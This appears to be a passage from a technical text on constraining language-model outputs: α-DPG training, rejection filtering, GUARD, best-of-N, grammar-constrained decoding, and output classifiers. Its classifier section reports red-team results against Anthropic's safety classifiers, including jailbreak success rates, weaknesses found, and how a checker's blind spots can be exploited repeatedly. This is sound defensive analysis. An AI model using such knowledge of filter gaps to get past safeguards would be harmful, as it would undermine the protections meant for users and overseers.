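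A more efficient method, the distributional policy gradient (DPG), samples from the model being trained and gives each valid output a weight of p*(y)/π(y). A valid output that has become ten times rarer than it is under the target gets a weight of ten. Calculating p*(y) requires the base model's acceptance rate for each prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated this rate from only four answers per problem, and using 128 gave no clear improvement. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also approximates forward KL within each group of sampled answers, because the training software cannot sample from the target directly.

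Forward KL penalizes invalid outputs only mildly. In the bigram experiment, the model with the lowest forward KL produced valid outputs just 39 percent of the time, barely more often than the base model.

Kruszewski and colleagues' method, α-DPG, lets the developer choose a compromise. It uses α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Each sampled output gets the score

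(p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1.

At α = 0.5, a valid output that the model produces 100 times too rarely scores 9, a valid output with the right probability scores 0, and an invalid output scores −1. At α = 0.999, the same outputs score about 0.005, 0 and −1, so training does little more than separate valid outputs from invalid ones, much like reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Very large scores make training unstable at low α, so the method caps them at 10.

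The α-divergence from the filtered distribution also splits into a penalty for invalid outputs and a term for wrong proportions among the valid ones. For a model with validity μ, the penalty is (1 − μ^α) / (α(1 − α)). If 10 percent of outputs are invalid, the penalty is about 0.1 near α = 0, 0.2 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.99. Raising α therefore puts more weight on validity relative to variety.

### Results in theorem proving

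Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. They held back 200 of 10,000 solvable problems for testing and trained on the rest. The reward was one for a proof that Lean accepted and zero otherwise. They ran each method for 200 training steps, with 512 attempted proofs per step.

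They then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
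| α-DPG, α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, KL penalty weight 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Training directly for pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| ReMax (reinforcement learning) | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| RLOO (reinforcement learning) | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| GPG (reinforcement learning) | 71.8 | 81.0 |

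Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increased the success rate of single attempts by almost 10 percentage points, but the model solved 14 fewer problems in 256 attempts. A model trained using GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer problems than the base model. It also used a narrower range of proof steps, with an entropy of 1.64 nats over Lean's proof commands, compared with 2.81 for the base model and 2.65 for α = 0.25. On one problem, it wrote the same proof 16 times in a row.

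The results are weaker evidence against reverse KL than they may seem, because in this experiment dropping the KL penalty reduced coverage much more than using reverse KL did. GRPO lost the most coverage when it had no penalty, and without one its target doesn't favor any particular mixture of correct proofs. With a penalty weight of 0.1 (λ = 10), it solved only three fewer problems than the best version of α-DPG, and its results were close to those for forward KL on both measures.

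None of the trained models came close to its target either. At λ = 10, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000, so even a problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts would be solved more than 99 percent of the time. The model trained with this penalty succeeded in only 61 percent of attempts overall. The table therefore compares models partway to their targets, and Kruszewski and colleagues leave open how much of the difference between values of α comes from the course of training and how much from its end point.

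A model that covers more of the target distribution also produces more invalid outputs. At α = 0.25, 38 percent of attempts fail, compared with 28 percent at α = 0.999. Failed proofs waste only computing time, because Lean rejects them. If the invalid outputs were dangerous medical advice, they would reach users unless a checker stopped them. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to constraints could be more of a concern when developers use such methods to align models with policies. Forward KL is therefore a better choice for a model whose outputs will pass through a filter than for one that writes to customers directly.

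### Other explanations for lost diversity

Several recent papers attribute the loss of diversity to causes other than reverse KL. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes it to a reward that counts only correctness, because the objective then has the same value however the model divides its probability among correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward. Both explanations fit the Lean results, where the collapse was worst without a penalty.

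A KL penalty can be enough to prevent collapse in simple cases, so reverse KL doesn't always make a model abandon good outputs. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) tested GRPO on a task with 100 possible actions in four groups, two of which earned the same reward. GRPO kept using both rewarded groups at every positive penalty weight they tried.

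Nicolicioiu and colleagues found a different problem in self-distillation, a method in which a model learns to imitate the answers it would give if it had seen a correct solution. In the same test, self-distillation settled on one rewarded group at every penalty weight. They show that its target tilts the base model by how much more likely each answer becomes once the model has seen the sample solution. Common answers tend to resemble the sample solutions, so they gain more than unusual answers that are just as correct. This makes the target itself narrower than the filtered distribution, so a better optimizer would only match the narrow target more closely.

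The result for GRPO depends on equal rewards. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group answers into strategies, which are roughly different ways of solving a problem. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five versions of RLVR, including GRPO with a KL penalty, and accuracy collapsed late in training with all five. They also prove that a fixed penalty cannot always prevent this. Once λ times the difference in reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough, the highest-scoring distribution puts nearly all its probability on one strategy.

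Suppose two strategies start out equally likely and a strategy's reward is its success rate. At λ = 10, a difference of 30 percentage points makes the better strategy 20 times as likely as the other. At λ = 1,000 (a penalty weight of 0.001), a difference of one percentage point makes it about 22,000 times as likely. An exact tilt on individual answers would avoid this by making successful attempts more likely within each strategy, but a model that cannot predict which attempts will succeed can only move probability between strategies.

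Limited sampling can narrow a model even if the optimizer is perfect. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that common correct answers are more likely to be sampled and rewarded, while rare ones may never be sampled. They therefore give correct answers a larger reward the less likely they are under the base model. This raised both pass@1 and pass@k, with gains of up to 6.7 percent on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It also changes the target, because the ideal model then spreads its probability more evenly over correct answers than the filtered distribution does.

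Training for too long may further reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that most updates in a standard run are overtraining when judged by what the model can solve given many attempts.

Reverse KL is sometimes the better choice for training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions as penalties for moving away from the base model, rather than as measures of distance to a target. Reverse KL gave better results in mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than was useful.

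The best penalty weight also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model and compared the penalty with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, a weight of 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, close to the original model's 0.91, and the model solved 83 percent of problems in at least one of eight attempts. Replay scored 0.56 for diversity and solved 80 percent. On the MathIR task, the same weight cut the share of problems solved in eight attempts to 21 percent, compared with 82 percent for replay.

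## Rejection filtering of finished outputs

Training can make an unwanted output rarer, but it cannot remove it. A filter can, because it acts after the model has finished writing.

### Draw, check, keep or redraw

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a complete output from the base model.
2. Run the checker on it.
3. If it passes, deliver it. If it fails, discard it and return to step 1.

The proof that this samples the filtered distribution exactly is short. On any one draw, the chance of drawing a particular allowed output y is a(y), and the chance of having to discard the draft is 1 − A₁, where A₁ is the acceptance rate. The procedure delivers y on draw number k if it discards k − 1 drafts and then draws y, which has probability (1 − A₁)^(k−1) × a(y). Adding this up over every k gives

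a(y) × (1 + (1 − A₁) + (1 − A₁)² + …) = a(y)/A₁,

which is the filtered distribution p*(y). The procedure never uses the model's probabilities, so a developer can filter a model that another company runs and that only returns text.

The same series gives the expected number of draws. The procedure needs more than k draws with probability (1 − A₁)^k, and summing these probabilities over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives an expected number of 1/A₁. The filtered distribution's KL divergence from the base model is −log A₁, so the expected number of draws is *e* raised to that divergence.

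The average number of drafts that filtering needs per reply therefore rises as allowed outputs become rarer. The pharmacy bot, whose filter passes 95 percent of drafts, needs an average of 1.05 per reply. A model that produces an allowed output once in 435 attempts needs an average of 435, and one time in 20 it needs more than about 1,300.

An acceptance rate averaged over all users' questions can hide much of the extra sampling that rejection filtering requires. Suppose the acceptance rate is 99.9 percent for 99 percent of questions and 1 percent for the rest. Overall, 98.9 percent of first drafts pass, but the average reply takes 1.99 drafts rather than the 1.01 that the overall rate implies, because the difficult questions take 100 drafts each on average.

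### Filtering toward a tilt

A checker can also sample the tilted distribution by keeping each draft with probability exp(−λ × energy). The same proof applies, with a(y) × exp(−λ × energy) in place of a(y). The acceptance rate is the sum of the tilted weights, which was 0.901 in the first pharmacy example, so the bot needs 1.11 drafts per reply on average.

A tilt usually discards more drafts than an exclusion aimed only at the worst outputs. In the example with clear, wordy, vague and dangerous replies, excluding only the dangerous ones takes 1.001 drafts on average per finished reply. The tilt takes 1.38 at λ = 1 and 1.63 at λ = 3, mostly because it also discards wordy and vague drafts.

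An acceptance probability cannot exceed one, so the developer also has to know the lowest energy any output can have. If a very rare reply had an energy of −5, the developer would have to add 5 to every energy, and at λ = 1 the bot would need about 150 times as many drafts. Reward models trained on human preferences often have no known best score, which makes exact rejection sampling of a tilt impractical with them.

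### Training a better proposal

When allowed outputs are rare, the developer can combine training with filtering. In GUARD, a method from Kim and colleagues, the developer first trains a model, the proposal, to approximate the filtered distribution, then draws from it until an output passes the checker. Training alone generally cannot reach the filtered distribution, but the proposal only has to come close because the checker removes any remaining unwanted outputs.

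Filtering a different model gives a different distribution, however. Write a′ for the proposal, A′ for its acceptance rate and g′ for the distribution of the outputs that pass. For every allowed output, a′(y) = A′ × g′(y). Putting this into the definition of the forward KL divergence gives

KL(p*‖a′) = Σ p*(y) × log( p*(y) / (A′ × g′(y)) ) = KL(p*‖g′) − log A′.

This is Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2. The left side is the proposal's error. On the right, KL(p*‖g′) is the distortion left after filtering, and −log A′ is the logarithm of the expected number of drafts. Neither term can be negative, so a proposal with a small error leaves little distortion and needs few drafts on average.

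The theorem also explains why GUARD trains on forward KL. A proposal that always produces the same allowed text has an acceptance rate of one, but its distortion is infinite, because the filter cannot restore the allowed texts that the proposal never produces.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two tasks that the base model rarely gets right. In the first, Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, writes 30 tokens of text that must contain the string "amazing". They trained the proposal with the distributional policy gradient (DPG), starting from texts the model wrote when prompted to include the word.

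| Method | Acceptance rate | Drafts per text | Distance from filtered distribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the base model | 0.0023 | 435 | 0 |
| GUARD | 0.416 | 2.4 | 0.633 |
| Force "amazing" as the last token if it has not appeared | 1 | 1 | 6.06 |

Filtering the base model (first row) causes no distortion but requires about 435 samples per accepted text, the log of which is 6.07 nats. Forcing the word (last row) requires no rejections but causes almost exactly 6.07 nats of distortion. With forcing, texts in which "amazing" appears naturally remain about as rare as before, and the rest end with it abruptly. GUARD reduces the log of the number of samples per accepted text to 0.88 nats but causes 0.633 nats of distortion.

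Training used 800,000 drafts. GUARD saves about 430 drafts per text compared with filtering the base model, so the savings match the drafts used in training after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for the training updates. Training only on base-model texts that pass the checker used the same number of drafts less effectively, because 800,000 drafts yield only about 1,840 such texts, while DPG finds them more often as the proposal improves.

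In the second task, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories must continue a sad opening so that a classifier scores the final sentence above 0.98 for joy. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, which cuts the average number of drafts needed per accepted story from 200 to about 3.3. DPG again stayed closer to the filtered distribution than either prompting or training on filtered texts.

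Prompting the model for the required content also raises the acceptance rate and needs no training, but the outputs that pass the filter are less varied. Kim and colleagues measured the average similarity between pairs of texts, where a higher score means less variety. On the "amazing" task, the score was 0.365 for the filtered base model, 0.372 for GUARD and 0.488 with prompting. On the story task, the scores were 0.876, 0.868 and 0.956, respectively. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the start of the text, and its stories turned cheerful too early.

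A developer could remove the remaining distortion with a more elaborate sampler. Kim and colleagues tried independent Metropolis–Hastings, which moves from one accepted text to another and converges to the filtered distribution in the long run. Each move takes at least as much computation as a full run of GUARD's filter, and the sampler converged very slowly.

Both tasks require the model to include something. A chatbot that only has to avoid something usually has a high acceptance rate, and Kim and colleagues note that plain filtering is then enough. They also suggest using GUARD for safety rules but did not test it on any.

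### When the checker makes mistakes

The exact proof concerns the outputs that the checker passes, and a real checker passes some unwanted outputs and fails some harmless ones. Suppose the base model produces an unwanted output once in 10,000 drafts. The checker has a miss rate of 1 percent, and it also fails 1 percent of harmless outputs, its false-alarm rate. In 100 million drafts, the results are:

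| | Passed | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless drafts | 98,990,100 | 999,900 |
| Unwanted drafts | 100 | 9,900 |

Filtering makes unwanted outputs a hundred times rarer, leaving about one in every million delivered. Of the discarded drafts, 99 percent were harmless, because harmless drafts are so much more common before filtering.

The odds of an unwanted output have fallen from 1 in 9,999 to 1 in 989,901, a factor of 99. A tilt with a yes/no score divides the odds by e^λ, so in aggregate this filter has the same effect as a tilt on the true labels with λ = ln 99, or about 4.6. For any checker,

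λ = ln( (1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate ).

Halving the miss rate raises λ to about 5.3, but eliminating false alarms raises it only from 4.595 to 4.605. False alarms use computing time and distort the distribution of harmless outputs, but at these rates they have almost no effect on how many unwanted outputs get through. Exclusion with an imperfect checker makes the outputs the developer wants to exclude less likely but still possible, so for those outputs it is a soft method.

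The filter matches a tilt only in the totals, not necessarily for each output. If the checker's mistakes were random, so that it passed any given unwanted output one time in 100, every unwanted output would become 99 times rarer relative to the harmless ones, as under the tilt. Requiring each draft to pass two checks would then square that factor and double λ to 9.2.

A deterministic classifier classifies the same output the same way every time, so running the check again changes nothing. It removes 99 percent of the unwanted probability and lets the other 1 percent through. The outputs it misses become about 1 percent more common, because the probability of the discarded drafts is spread over the outputs that pass. If the pharmacy's checker does not recognize dangerous advice in a certain dialect, it gives customers who write in that dialect no protection, and anyone who finds the gap can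 keep using it.

False alarms cluster in the same way. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model whose classifiers pass flagged requests to a weaker model. When outside groups tried to test it, the share of tasks passed to the weaker model varied widely between benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a share of 100 percent on ProgramBench, so a low average false-alarm rate was no help to someone doing that kind of work.

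A second checker helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers on about 7,000 attempts to get weapons-related information from a model. Two were separate language models, and the third was a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal values that the protected model already computes as it writes. In that comparison, the probe's scores correlated less with either language model's scores than the two language models' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger language model's let fewer attacks through than using either alone, while adding the smaller language model to the larger one gave only a modest gain.

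### Redrawing or refusing

When a draft fails the check, the software can send a fixed refusal instead of sampling another, so each request takes only one draft. Drafts that pass keep their original probabilities, and the refusal gets the total probability of those that fail.

With a perfect checker, redrawing is more useful than refusing because the customer always gets an answer. If the checker makes mistakes, the comparison depends on how often the base model produces an unwanted draft. When one draft in 10,000 is unwanted, both methods let through about one unwanted output per million requests, so they are practically equally safe. Refusing leaves 1 percent of harmless requests unanswered. Redrawing answers most of those, unless the checker rejected the draft because of its subject, in which case the next draft will probably fail too.

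On a question where 99 percent of the drafts are dangerous, however, redrawing until the checker passes a draft makes half of the delivered replies dangerous, even if the checker misjudges only 1 percent of dangerous drafts and 1 percent of harmless ones. Each draw has a 0.99 percent chance (0.99 × 0.01) of producing a dangerous draft that the checker passes, and the same chance (0.01 × 0.99) of producing a harmless draft that it passes. Refusing after the first failure delivers a dangerous reply in only 0.99 percent of requests, because the checker has only one chance to miss a dangerous draft.

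Limiting the number of drafts keeps most of the benefit of both. If the software refuses after three failures, dangerous replies to this question stay below 3 percent, and an ordinary question almost never reaches the limit. The same danger applies to GUARD, which is meant for cases where few base-model outputs pass. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce undesirable outputs when the checker doesn't match the developer's real requirement.

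A third option is to hand the request to another model. Anthropic chose this for Fable 5, which sends requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when classifiers connect them with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. Anthropic argued that a reply from a less capable model is a far better experience than a refusal. The delivered outputs are then a mixture from two models and no longer follow the filtered distribution of either.

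Users can see a refusal, and Anthropic tells them when the weaker model has answered, but they cannot see when an output has been redrawn. Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out in Anthropic's documentation. When a user asked for help developing advanced language models, these safeguards would make the model less effective without the user's knowledge, for instance by changing the prompt or the network's internal values. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison noted a day later that, after an outcry, the company had apologized and said it would make these safeguards visible.

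### Best of N

Best-of-N sampling generates N drafts, ranks them by score and returns the top one. With a yes/no score, it gives the same results as redrawing with a limit of N drafts, except that when every draft fails, it returns an unwanted output instead of a refusal. It also takes more compute, because it always generates N drafts, while redrawing usually stops after the first.

If the ranking places every allowed output above every unwanted one, best-of-N fails only when all N drafts are unwanted. This happens with probability p^N, where p is the probability that a draft is unwanted. For the pharmacy bot, with p = 0.05, four drafts reduce dangerous advice to about six replies in a million. On the question where 99 percent of drafts are dangerous, four drafts still fail 96 percent of the time, and 16 drafts fail 85 percent.

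How far the method moves the distribution is easiest to calculate when there are no ties. Let u be the share of base-model outputs that rank below a given output. The best of N drafts ranks below u with probability u^N, so best-of-N multiplies the output's probability by N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor over the delivered outputs. Since the average of ln u over those outputs is −1/N,

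KL(best-of-N‖a) = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. When single outputs have substantial probability, the formula is only an upper bound. In the first pharmacy example, two replies with zero energy make up 85 percent of the base model's output. Best-of-16 almost always returns one of them, so the divergence is −log 0.85, or 0.16 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore proposes a tighter estimate that uses the base model's probability of the chosen output.

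Best-of-N lies between tilting and exclusion. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(a‖best-of-N), by N − 1 − ln N. At N = 16 this bound is 12.2 nats, which is large but finite, whereas exclusion makes the divergence infinite. Best-of-N therefore leaves unwanted outputs possible, as a tilt does. Unlike a tilt, it uses only the order of the scores, so it works with a reward model that has no known maximum.

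A scorer's mistakes also limit what a larger N can achieve. Adding drafts makes the bad outputs that the scorer scores low rarer, but it makes the ones it overrates more common. An output can become at most N times as likely as in the base model, and one that the scorer wrongly ranks at the top comes close to that limit. If the scorer ranks a dangerous reply at the top and the base model writes it once in a million times, it would appear about 16 times in a million with N = 16.

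### Output classifiers in use

The most detailed published figures for filters on a large service come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trained these models on artificial examples written to fit a list of allowed and forbidden content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the classifiers check the reply while the model is still writing it, and a single flag blocks the rest, so users may see the beginning of a blocked reply.

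Anthropic reports that the first generation of classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent and refused an additional 0.38 percent of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the increase in computation by counting the tokens that each classifier reads and writes, assuming for simplicity that it checks whole outputs. With the classifiers, the share of successful attacks fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to an Anthropic statement relayed in Blockchain News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%*. If 86 percent of the same attacks would have succeeded without the filter, it missed about 5 percent of those, which corresponds to a λ of about 3 by the formula above.

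Cunningham and colleagues describe three successors. The first replaces the separate checks on the request and the reply with a single classifier that reads the reply in the context of the request. The second puts a small classifier in front of a larger one, so the larger one processes only about 10 percent of traffic. The third uses the probe as the first stage and, for anything the probe flags, combines the probe's score with a larger classifier's score. Paid testers attacked each system, and the table shows the number of attack methods that got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

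| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

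The drop in computation is the clearest result. The probe adds almost no computation, and it passes only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic puts the total added computation at about 1 percent.

The evidence on security is weaker. The single classifier and the small-then-large system had nearly the same rate of weaknesses per query. The newest system's rate was about 40 percent lower, but that rate is based on a single weakness, so the difference could easily be chance. The testers also worked with different questions and rewards for some of the systems. Outside the paid program, experts found a method that worked against the two-classifier system on all the questions, although it took substantial effort and automated tools.

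Refusal rates depend on where the developer sets the classifier's threshold. The first generation refuses 0.073 percent of traffic in the table but 0.38 percent in Anthropic's earlier figure because Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The newest system's 0.05 percent comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026, and includes both correct refusals and false alarms. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about one in 2,000, well below the 1 percent in the earlier calculation. Even so, if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

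Filters can block many more harmless requests when the forbidden subject is broad. Fable 5's classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and Anthropic said at launch that they intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. (A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.05 percent of queries.) Anthropic said that it had set the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they would catch some harmless requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent in testing. Unless the company also decided to accept more risk, most of the earlier interventions had been unnecessary. Many of them probably happened because the company had chosen to exclude nearly the whole subject, not because the classifiers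 misjudged requests.

The cybersecurity filter followed a similar course. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reported that, after the model's suspension, a new classifier blocked one known method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers a single known attack and is little guide to attacks nobody has tried yet. When Fable 5.1 followed in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that the company kept a wide safety margin because the model had become more capable, and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses.

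A filter is separate from the model, so a developer can change it for some users without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

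## Constrained decoding during generation

A filter discards a whole draft even if its only problem is one forbidden word near the end. Constrained decoding avoids this by ruling out forbidden tokens before the model writes them. Developers use it mostly for output that another program will read, such as a database query, where one misplaced bracket can make the whole text unusable.

### From grammar to mask

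The developer usually writes the constraint as a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts. In a grammar for simple sums, for example, an expression is either a digit or a digit followed by "+" and another expression, so "1+0+1" is valid and "0++" is not. Most tools accept context-free grammars, which can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets. These grammars cover the syntax of programming languages and JSON, a common data format.

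Software turns the grammar into a parser, a program that reads text from left to right and tracks what may come next. Each step of generation then works as follows:

1. The parser reads the text so far.
2. The software works out which tokens could follow it and still leave a way to finish a valid text.
3. The software masks all other tokens.
4. The software draws a token and adds it to the text.

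The mask allows only tokens that keep a valid ending within reach, and it allows the end-of-text token only when the text is already valid. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that these rules make every completed output valid. The proof does not depend on the model's probabilities, so it also holds for a poor model or a malicious prompt.

Tokens rarely match the symbols of the grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use the example "(bvand s t)", an operation on binary numbers. The grammar treats "bvand" as one symbol, but the model may write it in pieces, starting with "b" and "v". The parser advances only when a symbol is complete, so its state after "bv" is the same whichever operator is coming. A separate lexer tracks the characters of the unfinished symbol. After "bv", three candidates remain, "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor",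 so the mask allows the token "a", "l" or "o" and forbids "x".

Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so checking all of them at every step can be slow. Grammar tools do much of this work in advance, but that is impossible when the constraint is an arbitrary program. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws a token and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again. This gives the same distribution as a full mask and typically takes two or three checks per token. On a pattern-matching task, the method took 0.13 seconds per output instead of 6.91.

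### Why masking misses the filtered distribution

Suppose the base model begins half its texts with token L and half with token R, then completes a valid text with probability 0.01 after L and 0.99 after R. The mask allows both tokens because either can lead to a valid text, so half of the masked outputs begin with L. In the base model, valid texts that begin with L have a total probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and those that begin with R have 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. L therefore begins 1 percent of texts in the filtered distribution, so masking makes it 50 times too common.

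The mask takes into account whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not how likely the model is to write one. The missing quantity is the value function V(x), the probability that a partial text x ends as a valid one if the base model continues it. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, call it expected future grammaticality. By Bayes' rule, the filtered distribution continues x with token t with probability

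a(t | x) × V(xt) / V(x).

For L, this is 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.01. Masking in effect replaces every positive V with one and rescales, so it is exact if all allowed tokens at each step have the same V. Calculating V means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) note in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* that this is intractable even for a rule as simple as ending the text with the word "dog".

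The distortion of a finished text is easier to calculate. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Masking divides each token's probability by the Z for that step, so it produces the text y with probability

a(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

The filtered distribution divides a(y) by the same number, A₁, for every valid text. Masking therefore favors texts with a small product of Zs, meaning those where the mask removed the most probability during generation.

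Banning a common letter shows the distortion clearly. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B to summarize the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. The mask blocked the letter only when it came up, so the model could still start words that need an A. It produced phrases like "computionl modeles" and used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Over 25 such prompts, human raters scored the quality of the masked texts at 3.56 out of 5 on average. Unconstrained texts scored 4.68, but none avoided the banned letter.

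### Dead ends and endless outputs

An exact mask never runs out of allowed tokens, because it allows a token only if some valid ending remains. But many checkers detect a violation only when it happens. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that limits words to five characters. A sentence that has reached "a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not broken the rule, but almost nothing the model would naturally write next is allowed. With some checkers, every possible next token can fail, and the software has to go back and try another path.

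Masked generation may also never finish, in which case the guarantee about completed outputs does not apply. Parys and colleagues mention models that keep opening brackets. Suppose an expression is either a number or a pair of brackets around two more expressions, and the masked model opens a bracket with probability 0.6 each time it starts an expression. It finishes only if it writes a number or finishes both inner expressions, so the probability q of finishing satisfies q = 0.4 + 0.6q². The smaller solution, q = 2/3, is the one that applies, so a third of the outputs would go on forever. The base model could stop with its brackets still open, but the mask prevents this.

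In practice, a length limit cuts such outputs short and leaves them invalid. The developer can prevent this by including the limit in the constraint, so that the mask blocks a new bracket when too few tokens remain to close it.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to sample from the filtered distribution rather than the one masking produces. One algorithm for it, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), starts like masking, with V set to one for every allowed prefix. As it generates texts, it records how much probability the mask removes at each point, lowers its estimates of V for the prefixes that led there, and uses the new estimates for later texts.

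ASAp's estimates become exact in the limit, but they can take thousands of samples to get close. Until then, they are too high for prefixes ASAp has rarely visited, so it can favor a branch just because it hasn't explored it. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 test scripts for a database program, ASAp's samples were further from the filtered distribution than masking's.

Melcer and colleagues tested a version of ASAp that discards a draft at the first error and starts again. It is exact, but when a vowel was banned, it used an average of 321 model calls per output token, and most texts were only a few words long when they reached the limit of 2,000 calls. Their proposed method goes back only part of the way after an error. It used 4.2 calls per token, and its texts scored 4.52 for quality, almost as high as unconstrained texts. This method is not exact. In tests on three-letter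 strings where masking distorted the distribution, its KL divergence was roughly 30 to 70 percent of masking's.

Parys and colleagues' method, constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), is exact and faster than plain redrawing. It draws from the base model without a mask and discards invalid drafts, but it also records every token the grammar forbids at each point in a draft and removes the probability of those continuations from later draws. In the grammar for sums, a single failed draft, "0++", can rule out more than 60 percent of the base model's probability, compared with 9 percent if CARS recorded only the failed text. Because CARS removes only invalid texts, the valid ones keep their relative probabilities.

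CARS works best when most violations appear in the early tokens. If a text must have a certain word in position 20, each failed draft rules out only one of a huge number of ways to reach that position without it. On one set of database test scripts, none of the exact methods that Parys and colleagues tried with Qwen models produced 100 valid scripts in 2,000 drafts.

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, estimates V in advance. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 texts without a mask and label every token by whether the finished text was valid. They then train a small model to predict this label from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logit of each allowed token. The mask still applies, so every completed output is valid.

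SHIM was tested with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for expressions like "(bvand s t)". The table gives averages over the grammars, with the forward KL divergence measured on valid texts that the base model wrote.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

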